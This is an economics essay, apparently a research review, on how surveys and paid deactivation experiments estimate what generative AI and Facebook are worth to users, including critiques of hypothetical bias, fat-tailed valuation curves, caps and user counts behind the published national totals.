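The one-hour bids mostly measure the bother of deactivating an account and proving it, since hardly anyone misses Facebook for an hour. Corrigan and colleagues subtracted them from the longer bids to get closer to the value of Facebook itself.

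Two further auctions were for a year. After practising by bidding to sell the shoes they had on, 133 students and 138 local adults took part in person, and the researchers watched the winners close their accounts before paying them. A much larger group took part online. Many people refused to bid, including 41 of the students, and two students asked for more than $50,000. Leaving such people out, the researchers found a median bid of $200 for the students and $100 for both the local adults and the online group. The means were between $1,139 and $2,076.

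Leaving out people who refuse to sell lowers the results, because they probably value Facebook most. Corrigan and colleagues show that if everyone they removed belongs in the top half of valuations, the student median triples to $600 and the other two medians double to $200. A yes-or-no survey avoids this problem because refusing an offer is one of the two answers.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023), in *The Digital Welfare of Nations*, repeated the yes-or-no experiment on a far larger scale. They showed survey invitations to Facebook users in 13 countries, including the United States, Mexico, Germany, Romania, Japan and South Korea, and 39,717 people answered. Meta, which owns Facebook, was a partner in the study and employed several of the researchers. According to Savchuk (2024), in *How Much Is Your Favorite Free App Worth to You?*, an article from Stanford's business school,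 Meta had no veto over the results. The partnership let the researchers check Meta's records to see whether people had stopped using Facebook.

Each participant saw one of nine offers, worth between $5 and $100, to give up AI assistants for a month. The share who refused fell from 81% at $5 to 24% at $100. The median amount people would accept was $31 overall and ranged from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway. Each choice had a 2% chance of being carried out, although participants knew only that it might happen.

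What happened to the people whom the researchers selected is just as informative. Of the 379, only 170 tried to deactivate their accounts, and 113 succeeded and got their money. Brynjolfsson and colleagues blame the process, which took five steps and at least eight clicks, and the fact that they could reach people only by email, where a message about free money may well have ended up in the spam folder. They can't rule out that some people, when the moment came, decided that they would rather keep Facebook after all. For those people the true price was higher than the one they had accepted, and the $31 is too low. (The payment figures are puzzling too. The researchers report paying about $14,400 to the 113 people, an average of $127, with individual payments of up to $510, but they also say that no offer exceeded $100.)

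The two yes-or-no studies found fairly similar medians, $42 and $31 a month, although they were run in different years and countries and recruited people differently. Both are below the $59 and $99 that Sunstein's respondents asked for when no one would have to quit. This is consistent with people asking for more when the choice is imaginary, but Sunstein also let people name their own sums, so the studies aren't strictly comparable.

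### When nothing depends on the answer

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would do and what they do when the choice is real. Two well-known reviews estimated its size. John List and Craig Gallet (2001) combined 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated values by a factor of about three on average. James Murphy and colleagues (2005) reviewed 28 studies that asked about willingness to pay in the same way with and without real money. The median ratio of hypothetical to real values was only 1.35, but a few studies had very large ratios, which raised the mean to 2.6.

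Researchers who want to skip the payments can find support in these figures. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), a study that asked people how much they would pay for better answers from a language model, cites Murphy and colleagues for the view that paid and unpaid answers don't differ much. That is a fair summary of the typical study, but any single new study could be one of the few where they differ a lot.

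Hypothetical bias depends on the kind of good. Aoki and Akai (2022), in *Testing hypothetical bias in a choice experiment*, found none when they asked Japanese consumers to choose between mandarin oranges with different carbon footprints. People who bought real oranges in a laboratory would pay 0.53 yen for each gram of carbon emissions avoided, and people in three unpaid surveys said between 0.52 and 0.58 yen. The earlier food studies they list had mixed results, with bias for organic tomatoes but not for several kinds of beef steak. Other researchers found bias when people promised donations to the conservation charity WWF but not when they valued restaurant vouchers, perhaps because saying that one would give to charity makes a person look good.

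By that standard, AI assistants should be a fairly easy case, because they are private goods that respondents know well and the answers are anonymous. Murphy and colleagues also found less bias in studies that asked people to choose than in studies that asked them to name a figure, which favours the yes-or-no format. In their early work, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared hypothetical choices about Facebook with consequential ones and concluded that the methods agreed.

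But most of this evidence concerns WTP, and List and Gallet found a larger bias for WTA. The bias could also go in either direction. A respondent who refuses an imaginary $100 gives up nothing and can enjoy feeling that her tools are worth more than that, which makes the estimate too high. The estimate can also be too low, because someone who accepts the imaginary money doesn't have to write tomorrow's report without help. This second error is a real possibility, judging by the Facebook users who accepted an offer and then never deactivated their accounts.

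The AI surveys have all been hypothetical, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge is a problem. If the March 2026 mean of $124.50 a month were too high by a factor of 1.35, the true figure would be about $92, and if it were too high by a factor of three, about $42. The researchers argue that the bias is probably similar in every wave, so the change over time is more trustworthy than the level. That is reasonable for surveys a few months apart, but the bias would change if people came to depend on AI so heavily that they could no longer picture a month without it, or if some of them tried such a month and learned how they felt.

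### Paying people to give up AI

It seems nobody has yet paid a group of AI users to go without all AI tools and checked that they did. Several studies have come close in different ways.

Some studies have used real or partly real money but asked for WTP. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people talked to four AI assistants and bid for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers picked one assistant at random, and anyone whose bid covered the cost of providing it could buy it at that cost. The instructions explained why bidding too low or too high would be a mistake, and participants had to pass two comprehension checks. *Artificial Aesthetics* gave participants a $15 bonus that they could spend on premium access to the model they preferred, but the paper describes the bids as hypothetical or only weakly incentivised. A registered trial, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints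 and Varying Financial Incentives*, uses BDM to measure what people will pay for an AI's advice while they count objects in pictures. All three measure the value of gaining one assistant for a limited use, which may be a small fraction of what people would accept to give up every assistant they have.

In *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) planned to ask a French sample of about 10,000 people what payment they would accept to stop using AI for personal matters for a week. Their public registration lists this as a secondary outcome and mentions no plan to carry out the choices. In a University of Calgary study, *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases*, participants install a tool that blocks AI on their computers. Over about two weeks, they go from normal use to a block they can bypass, then to a full block,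 then back to normal use. They aren't asked for a price, but the study shows that people will agree to go without AI for a while and that software can enforce part of the restriction.

The payments would not be a serious obstacle. The seven offers in the AI surveys average about $126. If a researcher put the same question to 2,000 users and carried out one choice in 20, the payments would total about $12,600 even if all 100 people selected had accepted. Carrying out one in 200, as in the first Facebook experiment, would cost a tenth as much but leave only about ten people to follow, too few to learn how many of those who accept actually give up their assistant.

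Checking that someone has stopped using AI is much harder than checking that she has stopped using Facebook. A Facebook user has one main account, and either a friend or the company can see whether she has logged in. The average AI user has two or three products and can use some chatbots without an account. She has at least one product on her phone and may have another on her employer's computer. If the researcher changes her password, as in the Dutch laboratory, she can open a new account in a minute or ask her flatmate to type the question. One company's records would show only that she had stopped using that company's product.

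Browser software can record more. *Join the study*, from the University of Pennsylvania and Northeastern University, asks volunteers to install an extension that, for ten days, records their browsing and copies the pages they see on Google, ChatGPT and Gemini. Such an extension would catch most chatbot use on a person's own computer, but not use on a phone app or a second computer. Researchers could also collect screenshots of the phone's screen-time report, which lists the apps used each day, and the history that some AI companies let users download.

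Gaps in the monitoring would distort the prices. A user who needs $40 to give up AI might accept $5 if she expects to get away with using it on her work laptop, and the study would then report a value that is far too low. Heavy monitoring has the opposite effect. If an offer of $50 comes with software that records every page she visits, she may refuse because of the software rather than the AI.

One solution is to have everybody in the study install the software first, for a flat fee, and only then offer them money to give up AI. The loss of privacy would be the same whether they accepted or refused, so it would no longer affect the choice. People who object to the software wouldn't join, though, and they may use AI differently from those who don't mind. Researchers could also use the one-hour auction from Corrigan and colleagues to ask a separate group what they would want for a single hour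 without AI, which would give an estimate of the bother to subtract.

Researchers could also ask for a promise they can check. Participants might give up chatbot apps and websites on their own phones and computers, rather than "all AI tools", and keep AI summaries in search results and whatever their employer provides. The price would be lower than for a complete ban, but it would be clear what it covered.

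A cheaper method would be to have people give up something that is easier to check than AI, and to estimate AI's value from that. In the 13-country study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used real choices to value Facebook, then had people compare it with nine other services in a best-and-worst exercise, and used the rankings to turn the Facebook value into values for the rest. AI assistants could be valued the same way if they were added to the list. But the rankings would still be hypothetical, and they can be noisy. Of the 16,061 people whose lists happened to contain two different sums of money, a third failed a check on whether they had ranked the sums sensibly.

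The most useful design would compare hypothetical and real choices in the same study. A researcher could ask half the sample the usual hypothetical question and tell the other half that some of their choices will be carried out, keeping the offers, the month and the list of forbidden tools the same. Any difference between the halves would be an estimate of hypothetical bias for AI specifically, which later surveys could use to correct their figures without paying anyone to quit. With 1,000 users in each half, the study would have a good chance of detecting a difference of six or seven percentage points in the share who refuse.

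## What AI users have said since 2024

No one has yet compared real and hypothetical choices about AI, so the main evidence is four surveys of American AI users about hypothetical choices. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis, Felix Eggers, Sophia Kazinnik and David Nguyen have conducted them since late 2024, most recently in July 2026.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues recruit people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay members of the public to take part in studies, and set quotas so that age, gender and ethnicity match the US Census. Participants first say whether they have heard of generative AI and how often they use it. Those who have used it tick the products they used in the past month, say what they use AI for and whether they use it at work, and then get their single yes-or-no offer. Half of the participants finished within 3 minutes 15 seconds. Participants seem to have read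 the questions, since nobody ticked the invented product on the list and 99.7% passed a question that told them which answer to choose.

| Survey | Users | Median for a month | Mean for a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 502 | $0.52 | – |
| July 2025 | 1,491 | $3.39 | $98.00 |
| March 2026 | 1,908 | $11.48 | $124.50 |

The first row deserves the least weight. If the smallest offer was $1, as in the later surveys, the $0.52 comes from extending the fitted curve below the data. It then shows only that more than half of a small sample would have quit for a dollar. (The paper dates this survey to December 2024 in a footnote and to November in a chart caption.)

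The total value of AI to American users reached $183 billion a year in July 2026, according to the web page where Brynjolfsson and colleagues track the results. That was 58% more than a year earlier and 6% more than in March. The average value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the growth since then came from new users. At March's average, a total of $183 billion would require about 122 million users, compared with 115 million in March. The average could have fallen without any existing user valuing AI less, because people who take up a tool late often have less use for it.

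### The $97 billion for 2024

The best-known figure from this work is older than the paper. In an August 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article, *AI's overlooked $97 billion contribution to the economy*, Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated the consumer surplus from generative AI at about $97 billion. The extract in a Marginal Revolution blog post, *The consumer surplus from AI*, attributes that sum to "2024 alone". Another blog post, *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025), quotes the calculation as 82 million users times $98 a month times 12 months.

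This is hard to reconcile with the table above. The only survey the paper dates to 2024 had 502 participants and a median of 52 cents, and the paper's $98 comes from July 2025. Collis gives a third account in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, a set of slides from December 2025, which attributes the $98 to a survey of 2,000 people at the end of 2024. The slides also give the share of users who would have kept AI at each offer.

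| Offer for a month without AI | Users who would keep AI | Users who would take the money |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 55.9% | 44.1% |
| $3 | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| $7 | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| $20 | 42.1% | 57.9% |
| $55 | 28.4% | 71.6% |
| $150 | 27.5% | 72.5% |
| $400 | 12.2% | 87.8% |

These shares can't come from the survey of 502 people. Its median was 52 cents, so fewer than half of users should have refused $1, but 56% did. The shares fit the July 2025 survey much better. The share of users who refused drops below half between $3 and $7, and a straight line between those two points gives a median of about $3.60, close to the paper's $3.39.

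Most likely, the $98 comes from July 2025, just before the newspaper article appeared, and only the number of users dates from late 2024. That number fits, since 40% of the 205.8 million American adults under 65 is 82.3 million. The paper combines the same $98 with a later adoption rate of 48% to get $116 billion for 2025.

If that is right, the $97 billion comes from multiplying the number of users in 2024 by valuations from 2025, and it is probably too high for 2024. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had published a lower figure in a March 2025 question-and-answer piece from their Stanford laboratory, in which Collis put the 2024 benefit at "around $50 billion", or about $51 a month for each of the 82.3 million users. If the date on Collis's slides is right after all, the mean took about fifteen months to rise from $98 to $124.50, nearly twice as long as the paper's dates imply.

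The author of *Accounting for free goods in GDP* also assumed that the AI participants, like those in the Facebook experiment, might really have had to quit. None of them did. (Collis reports that Facebook users wanted 3.5 times as much when the choice was real, so a consequential AI survey might well produce higher figures.)

### How much the median can tell

Collis's shares also show how the mean can be almost thirty times the median. About 44% of users would have given up every AI tool for a month for $1, and 12% would have refused $400. Raising the offer from $1 to $20 reduces the share who would keep AI by only 14 percentage points.

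Because the curve is so flat there, a small change in the answers moves the median a long way. The median would have been about $8 if every share had been four points higher, and less than $2 if every share had been four points lower. Each offer went to a little over 200 people, so a single share could be off by six or seven points by chance. Fitting one curve to all seven offers reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

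The same arithmetic makes the rise to $11.48 look less dramatic. If the shares are from July 2025, between 40 and 45% of users would have refused about $11.50 then, and half would have refused it in March 2026. The median more than tripled because five to ten users in every hundred would have answered differently, which is probably more than chance given the sample sizes.

The paper's text twice gives the 2025 median as $2.27, but its main table gives $3.39. The increase is fivefold from $2.27 and a little over threefold from $3.39. Collis's shares support the table's figure, and $2.27 may be left over from an earlier draft.

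The mean, which depends mostly on the people who refuse large offers, rose less, by 27%. It is steadier than the median in this series, even though the median is usually safer when a few people give extreme answers.

### Who values AI most

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the March 2026 survey to estimate how the median differs between groups of users who are otherwise alike.

| Comparison | Difference in the monthly median |
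|---|---|
| Regular users and infrequent users | $36.90 |
| Asian and white users | $19.40 |
| Men and women | $9.40 |
| People who use AI for work and those who don't | $9.10 |
| One standard deviation older | $6.00 |
| People with a paid subscription and those without | $2.90 |

Frequency of use is the strongest predictor of people's answers. People use a tool often because it is worth something to them, so we can infer little about causes from this result, but its absence would have been worrying. In the researchers' model, one step up in frequency, such as from occasional to regular use, has about the same effect on the answer as cutting the offer to a sixth. Combined with the $36.90 difference, this suggests medians of very roughly $1 for people who have tried AI once or twice, $6 for occasional users and $38 for regular ones. The overall median can therefore rise just because more occasional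 users become regular ones.

Willingness to accept an offer also varied with what people used AI for. Those who used it to look up information were 7.4 percentage points less likely to accept, other things being equal. The difference was 6.4 points for technical help, such as programming or data analysis, and 4.6 points for practical guidance. Using AI for writing, which 54% of users do, made no clear difference, and neither did using it to make images or video.

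Women were 11 percentage points more likely than men to accept an offer. The gap shrank to 6.5 points after the researchers adjusted for how often people use AI and for what, so different habits account for about two-fifths of it. A general tendency for men to ask for more money in surveys is unlikely to explain the rest, because women asked for more in the Facebook experiments. Older people placed a higher value on both Facebook and AI, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues' slides from May 2025 and the AI paper, but the reason is less clear. They may get more from AI, or they may need a larger sum to change a habit.

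A college degree made no significant difference, and income made none once the researchers had allowed for how people use AI.

Subscribers value AI enough to pay for it, but having a subscription has only a small effect on the sum users ask for to give it up. One reason is that this sum measures what AI is worth to them after the fee. Suppose a subscriber who pays $20 a month would want $15 a month to quit, and a similar free user would want $12. Their answers differ by $3, but AI is worth $35 a month to the subscriber and $12 to the free user. The comparison also holds frequency of use constant, which removes much of the difference between subscribers and free users.

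This explanation is weaker for people whose employers pay the fee. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that subscribers gain the most from AI. Three-quarters of the users in the sample pay nothing, and their surplus is nearly as large as that of subscribers after adjusting for how they use AI.

The lack of a clear difference between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude suggests that people care more about having an assistant than about which one they have. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Competition in Generative AI*, using the card payments of 174 million American consumers. They estimate that people have much weaker preferences for particular providers than for AI overall, and that people increasingly treat the services as close substitutes. If so, losing any one company would leave most of the surplus intact, as long as its rivals stayed open.

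Brynjolfsson and colleagues find it unsurprising that valuations rose, since the models had improved. The similar valuations across tools are only weak evidence against this explanation. If better models made such a difference, people who used the best one should have asked for more money to give it up. But about 81% of participants used ChatGPT and many used more than one product, so the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude groups contain many of the same people.

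### Who counts as a user, and who answers

The survey counts anyone who has ever tried generative AI as a user. In March 2026, 15.4% of the sample had used it only "once or twice". Someone who asked ChatGPT for a poem in 2023 and never used it again would lose nothing by giving it up, so they should accept any offer. If AI were worth nothing to everyone in this group, the mean for the remaining users would be $147, compared with $124.50 for all users.

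The definition of a user also affects how many people the average describes. Three in four American adults have used generative AI, but fewer than half use it every week, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report from CCIA, a trade association of technology companies. An average that includes people who tried AI once describes the first group. To describe regular users, researchers need to exclude those people from both the average and the head count.

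The quotas make the sample look like American adults in general, but the survey is supposed to describe AI users. In March 2026, 36.5% of the participants were 55 or older, about the same share as among all adults. AI users are probably younger than adults in general. Egan and colleagues find, for example, that younger people are more likely to pay for AI. Since older participants were less likely to accept an offer, having too many of them would make the estimates slightly too high.

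The participants may also be more enthusiastic about AI than most users. A quarter of them had a paid subscription, while Egan and colleagues found that only 2.9% of American consumers were paying for a major AI service in April 2026. The two shares aren't directly comparable, because the survey left out people who had never used AI and counted subscriptions that employers pay for. Still, those differences may not explain the whole gap.

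People who take surveys for money have their own reasons to want AI. *PRISM-X*, which also recruited on Prolific, paid £12 an hour. If an assistant helped a participant do five more hours of online work a month at that rate, losing it would cost her £60, several times the median valuation. Brynjolfsson's slides list "professional respondents" and people who answer with the help of language models as growing problems for survey research. The AI surveys use Prolific's tools to detect bots and machine-written answers. In the questionnaire, the researchers also assure participants that they aren't checking whether anyone uses AI to fill in surveys, evidently expecting some to be nervous about admitting it.

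The sample may also bias the result in the other direction, because people who take short surveys for a small payment may find $10 more tempting than the average AI user would. The survey can't show which effect is larger, but asking the same question of people recruited by post or telephone would be one way to find out.

The wording of the offer is a further weakness, because some participants could take "any AI tool" to mean just one. The offer also uses the term "AI tool", while nearly every other question about the technology uses "Generative AI". Naming ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot probably helps most people understand the offer correctly. A new survey could make clear that the offer covers all the tools by adding "you would not be able to use any of them".

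### Other valuations of AI

The same researchers have produced another figure that is hard to reconcile with this series. In December 2024 and March 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked 33,000 Americans on Prolific about goods and services ranging from eggs and fridges to apps and electricity. Each person answered 15 questions in about two and a half minutes. The median valuation of a month of ChatGPT was $25, comparable to that of eating bananas or going to museums. Brynjolfsson described the results as "very preliminary".

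Only half of the participants used ChatGPT. Including the others would have brought the median close to zero, so the $25 must be the median for users alone. Yet in the small December 2024 survey, the median user would have given up *all* AI tools for 52 cents. Losing one tool can't be worse than losing them all, so the two results can't both be right for the same people.

The small sample explains some of the difference, and the larger survey may have left out people who had barely tried ChatGPT. The setting could matter too, because people who have just put a price on their fridge may think about ChatGPT differently from people who have just spent two minutes answering questions about AI. The same team got medians almost fifty times apart on the same website at about the same time, so any one median is much less certain than the survey's sample size suggests. The changes within the AI series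 are more informative, because the surveys from July 2025 onwards had similar designs and sample sizes. But the two lists of offers suggest that the researchers changed the offers between July 2025 and March 2026, which would make even those surveys slightly different.

Other teams have studied what people want from AI, but not what they would accept to give it up entirely. *Demand for Conversational AI*, by Ash, Capozza and Galletta, used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge versions of a product that differ in features such as price and privacy. The 1,989 American participants were most interested in practical uses such as administrative help and least interested in a chatbot for romance. Making the service free increased interest sharply, but had a smaller effect for friendship and romance.

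The participants also believed that other people were more interested than they said they were themselves, and the gap was widest for the least popular uses. Ash and colleagues interpret this as embarrassment. Once they correct for it, the estimated consumer surplus from a free romantic companion becomes positive. If they are right, surveys may underestimate AI's value to people who use it for company. About 22% of the users in the March 2026 survey used AI for self-expression, a category that includes chitchat, relationships and role play. Embarrassment may matter less in a yes-or-no offer, though, because people don't have to say which use they would miss.

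*LifeVal* (2026) describes a survey of what people would pay for AI's help with particular everyday activities. The researchers checked the answers against what households spend on each activity, what people in the related occupation earn and how people feel while doing it. For legal services, for instance, they used spending on legal fees and lawyers' wages. These measures were only moderately related to what people said they would pay for AI help (*R*² of about 0.4, where 1 is a perfect match). Some mismatch is reasonable, because people may want help with a chore they would never hire anyone to do. But the mismatch means that household budgets are a poor guide to where people would value AI most.

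More estimates of willingness to pay are coming. In *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, a registered experiment, American adults choose between assistants so that researchers can estimate what they would pay for particular features. Valuations from outside the United States are harder to find. The French survey that Fréget, Reshef and Senik have planned may be one of the first.

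## From yes-or-no answers to a national total

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that AI was worth $172 billion a year to American users in March 2026. They fitted a curve to 1,908 yes-or-no answers, measured the area under it to get a mean monthly value per user, and multiplied that by the number of users and by twelve. The first and last steps are fairly routine, but the second depends heavily on where the researchers stop measuring the area.

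### Fitting the curve

The survey shows how many people refused at seven offers between $1 and $500. To fill in the sums between, Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a logit model, a standard way of relating a yes-or-no answer to a number. In their version, the share of users who would keep AI when offered *p* dollars is

*S*(*p*) = 1 / (1 + (*p*/*m*)ᵇ)

Here *m* is the median valuation. When the offer equals *m*, *p*/*m* is 1 and the share is one half. The exponent *b* determines how quickly users switch from refusing to accepting as the offer rises. If *b* is large, most users have similar prices and nearly all of them switch within a narrow range of offers, whereas a small *b* means that their prices are spread widely.

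The paper gives the median ($11.48) and the mean ($124.50) but not *b*. Only one value of *b*, about 0.41, produces that mean from that median. A regression elsewhere in the paper, which estimates how much a higher offer raises acceptance, implies nearly the same value (0.42). With *b* at 0.41, doubling the offer raises the odds that a user accepts by only a third.

| Offer for a month without AI | Users who would keep AI, according to the fitted curve |
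|---|---|
| $1 | 73.1% |
| $10 | 51.4% |
| $20 | 44.3% |
| $50 | 35.4% |
| $100 | 29.2% |
| $200 | 23.7% |
| $500 | 17.5% |

These percentages are calculations from the published median and mean. At the top they don't match what Brynjolfsson and colleagues report, which is that 12% of respondents refused $500. A smooth curve with only two adjustable numbers can't pass through every point, so it may simply run too high there. If the curve is right up to $200 and the share then falls in a straight line to 12%, the mean is about $118 instead of $124.50, and the total is about $163 billion. (The 12% could also be left over from the earlier survey. In Collis's slides, 12.2% of users refused the top offer, which was $400.)

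### From the curve to $172 billion

The mean valuation is the area under the curve, from an offer of zero up to the cap *P*:

mean = ∫₀ᴾ *S*(*p*) d*p*

With a cap of $500 this comes to $124.50 per user per month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues multiply it by 115.33 million users and then by 12:

$124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 = $172.3 billion

(Multiplying by 12 assumes that a year without AI is exactly twelve times as bad as a month.)

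The cap counts anyone who would want more than $500 as wanting exactly $500. By the fitted curve, that applies to 17.5% of users, or about 20 million people. At $500 each, they contribute $88 of the $124.50 mean, or 70%, and about $121 billion of the national total. The survey provides almost no information about how much more than $500 these people would actually want.

### What a different cap would do

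The cap is $500 because that was the largest offer in the survey. The next table changes only the cap and keeps the fitted curve, the median and the number of users the same.

| Cap | Mean for a month | National total for a year |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $65 | $89 billion |
| $400 | $106 | $147 billion |
| $500 | $125 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | $202 | $279 billion |

Raising the cap from $200 to $1,000 triples the total, even though the survey answers stay the same. Around $500, each extra dollar on the cap adds about $240 million a year. The $1,000 row is the least certain because it relies on extending the curve beyond the largest sum the researchers offered.

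Removing the cap doesn't solve the problem, because the mean then becomes infinite. For large offers, the share who refuse is close to (*m*/*p*)ᵇ, and the area under that curve is finite only if *b* is greater than 1. When *b* is below 1, the area up to an offer of *P* grows without limit, in proportion to *P*¹⁻ᵇ. With *b* at 0.41, the curve implies that almost 1% of users would refuse a million dollars for a month without AI, which hardly anyone would believe. The curve describes answers to offers between $1 and $500 and isn't reliable far outside that range.

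### An old problem in valuation surveys

Environmental economists call this the problem of fat tails. Many people still give the high-value answer at the largest sum in the survey, so the mean depends on the part of the curve beyond that sum, which nobody has observed. Kerr (2000), in *Dichotomous choice contingent valuation probability distributions*, showed how little the data help to determine that part. He took 824 answers from a postal survey about cleaning up the Waimakariri River near Christchurch, New Zealand, in which each household said whether it would pay a stated sum between $2 and $297 a year. He fitted 18 different curves to these answers.

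Several curves gave an infinite mean, and the finite means ranged from $94 to $308. Two of the best-known curves, the log-logistic (used by Brynjolfsson and colleagues) and the Weibull (common in studies of how long machines last), fitted the answers equally well. The log-logistic gave a median of $44 and an infinite mean, while the Weibull gave a median of $48 and a mean of $171. The two curves differ mainly above the highest offer, where there are no answers to test them against. Kerr concluded that it is "not possible to estimate our way out" of the problem.

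One response is to keep raising the amount until everyone switches their answer. Parsons and Myers (2016), in *Fat Tails and Truncated Bids in Contingent Valuation*, tried this with a survey about the red knot, a shorebird that stops in Delaware Bay on its way north. They asked 1,382 people in New Jersey and Delaware whether they would vote for a programme to protect the bird if their household had to pay a one-time tax of between $25 and $10,000. At $10,000, 23% still voted yes.

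If Parsons and Myers had made no offers above $200, their mean would have been $102 per household. Including offers up to $500 would have doubled it, and the full range gave $2,254. The median was $89 in every case. The largest mean implied that people in the two states valued the programme at more than $15 billion, or at least $400,000 for each additional bird, although only 12% of respondents had heard of the red knot before the survey. Parsons and Myers write that the highest offer "nearly dictates outcomes". It accounted for between 69% and 91% of the mean, depending on where the range ended, which is similar to the 70% in the AI survey.

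AI users know what they would be giving up, so their answers should be more considered than those of people who have just learned that a bird exists. But the AI question asks for willingness to accept (WTA), which removes one check on unrealistic answers. A yes to a $10,000 tax is often plainly unrealistic because the respondent couldn't afford it, but anyone can refuse $10,000 without exceeding their budget.

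### Ways to handle the tail

The most common remedy, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues use, is to calculate the mean only up to the highest offer. *Willingness to pay for basic research* (2016), a survey about the Large Hadron Collider particle accelerator, repeats three standard arguments for doing this: a person's value can't be infinite because income limits it, stopping early reduces the influence of a few extreme answers, and the resulting means can be added up across people. The income argument works for WTP but not for WTA. The other two still apply, but neither is a reason to stop at $500 rather than $400 or $1,000.

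Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their $500 cap as conservative because some users would want more. This is correct if the answers are sincere. Ready and Hu (1995), in *Statistical Approaches to the Fat Tail Problem for Dichotomous Choice Contingent Valuation*, likewise describe a mean calculated only up to a maximum amount as a lower bound.

Parsons and Myers disagree because they doubt the answers are sincere. They regard fat tails as a symptom of hypothetical bias, in which some people vote yes to show support and barely consider the sum. Since researchers assign the offers at random, such people should be just as common among those who see a small offer, where their answers look reasonable. A cap hides the problem without removing it. Suppose that 10% of AI users would refuse any offer in a survey because they dislike the question, but would take $5 if the money were real. With a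 $500 cap, they would add about $50 to the mean and almost $70 billion to the national total.

Hypothetical bias probably doesn't fully explain the fat tail, since the Facebook experiment had one too, and there each user's choice had a 1 in 200 chance of counting. A similar experiment with AI would help to show how much of the tail reflects what people would actually accept, especially if each choice had a better chance of counting.

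Other remedies avoid assuming a particular curve. The Turnbull estimator counts each person at the lowest value consistent with their answers. It treats someone whose price lies between $150 and $400 as wanting $150, and someone who refuses the top offer as wanting exactly that offer. This gives a minimum for the mean. The Kriström estimator joins the observed shares with straight lines, then extends the last line until it reaches zero. A simpler version stops at the top offer.

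Collis's slides give the share of respondents who refused each of seven offers, so we can try all three methods on real answers about AI. The last column is based on 98.78 million users, the number Brynjolfsson and colleagues assume for 2025.

| Method | Mean for a month | National total for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Turnbull lower bound | $75 | $89 billion |
| Straight lines, stopping at $400 | $98 | $116 billion |
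| Straight lines, extended to zero | $110 | $131 billion |

In the last row, the line reaches zero at about $600, which assumes that nobody would want more than that. The range is fairly typical. Lewis, Richardson and Whitehead (2024), in *Fat Tails, Flat Tails, and Willingness to Pay*, recomputed 120 data sets from published surveys and found that the Kriström mean was on average 2.1 times the Turnbull mean, or 1.6 times without two extreme cases. In one data set it was almost 37 times as large. The gap gets this large when the last two offers get nearly the same answers, because the line is then almost flat and reaches zero only at a very high price. When only 2% of people agree at the highest price, as in a textbook example that they rework, the two methods give similar results, $21 and $18.

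*Robust and Efficient Estimation of Potential Outcome Means under Random Assignment* (2020) points out that, in general, a survey with only a few offers can establish a lower bound on the mean but not the mean itself. Any higher estimate depends on an assumption about people whose prices lie between the offers or above the highest one. In *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025) note that researchers often mistake the Turnbull figure for an estimate of the mean.

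Some economists instead force the curve down to zero at a sum they estimate from the data. Ready and Hu proposed this "pinching" to get a best guess rather than a minimum, but they warn that the result tends to be highly variable. With Kerr's river data, the pinched curve gave a plausible mean of $134, but the 95% confidence interval ran from $100 to $9,431.

A follow-up question can at least show how seriously people meant their answers. Parsons and Myers asked respondents how certain they were, on a scale of 1 to 10, that they would really vote the same way, and gave less weight to uncertain answers. This reduced the mean at the highest cap from $2,254 to $1,030. The same question would add a few seconds to an AI survey and would be most useful for people who refuse $200 or $500.

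### Counting the users

Compared with the cap, the number of users looks like a simple matter of arithmetic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take the 206.29 million Americans aged 18 to 64 and multiply by 56%, the share of adults who used generative AI according to surveys by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming. (The published count of 115.33 million implies a rate just under 56%.)

The count leaves out teenagers. It also leaves out everyone aged 65 and over, although the valuation survey has no upper age limit. Including older people could raise the total noticeably, since each additional 10 million users with an average valuation would add $15 billion a year.

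The total also depends on when the usage rate was measured. For July 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a rate of 48%, which Bick and colleagues measured in early 2025. By August 2025 the rate was 55%, which would have made the July total about $133 billion instead of $116 billion. The March 2026 count uses a rate of 56% from November 2025, so it may be slightly out of date too.

The average and the count also have to describe the same people. The newspaper article behind the $97 billion figure, as quoted in *Accounting for free goods in GDP*, called its 82 million people "regular users", but the survey average includes people who have barely tried AI. The March 2026 average of $147 leaves such people out, on the assumption that AI is worth nothing to them. Multiplying that average by all 115.33 million users would give a total of $203 billion, which is $31 billion too high.

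### Where the growth came from

The published total rose by $56 billion between July 2025 and March 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain the rise by splitting it into three parts on the web page where they track the results. The first is how much the total would have risen if only the average value had changed, and the second is how much it would have risen if only the number of users had changed. The remainder is the interaction, which here is the increase in average value multiplied by the number of additional users.

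| Source of the rise | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Higher values | 98.78 million × $26.50 × 12 | $31.4 billion |
| More users | 16.55 million × $98 × 12 | $19.5 billion |
| Interaction | 16.55 million × $26.50 × 12 | $5.3 billion |

On these figures, higher values per user account for more than half of the growth in the total. The number of users grew by 17%, from 98.78 million to 115.33 million. The paper's conclusion gives user growth as 21%, but that can't be right, because a 21% rise in users and a 27% rise in value per user would have increased the total by 54%, and it rose by 48%.

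A more serious problem with the comparison is that the two means probably have different caps. Connecting Collis's shares with straight lines and taking the area underneath, up to $400, gives $98.06, almost exactly the $98 that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report for July 2025. The March 2026 mean stops at $500. If the earlier survey did stop at $400, part of the increase comes from counting the tail between $400 and $500.

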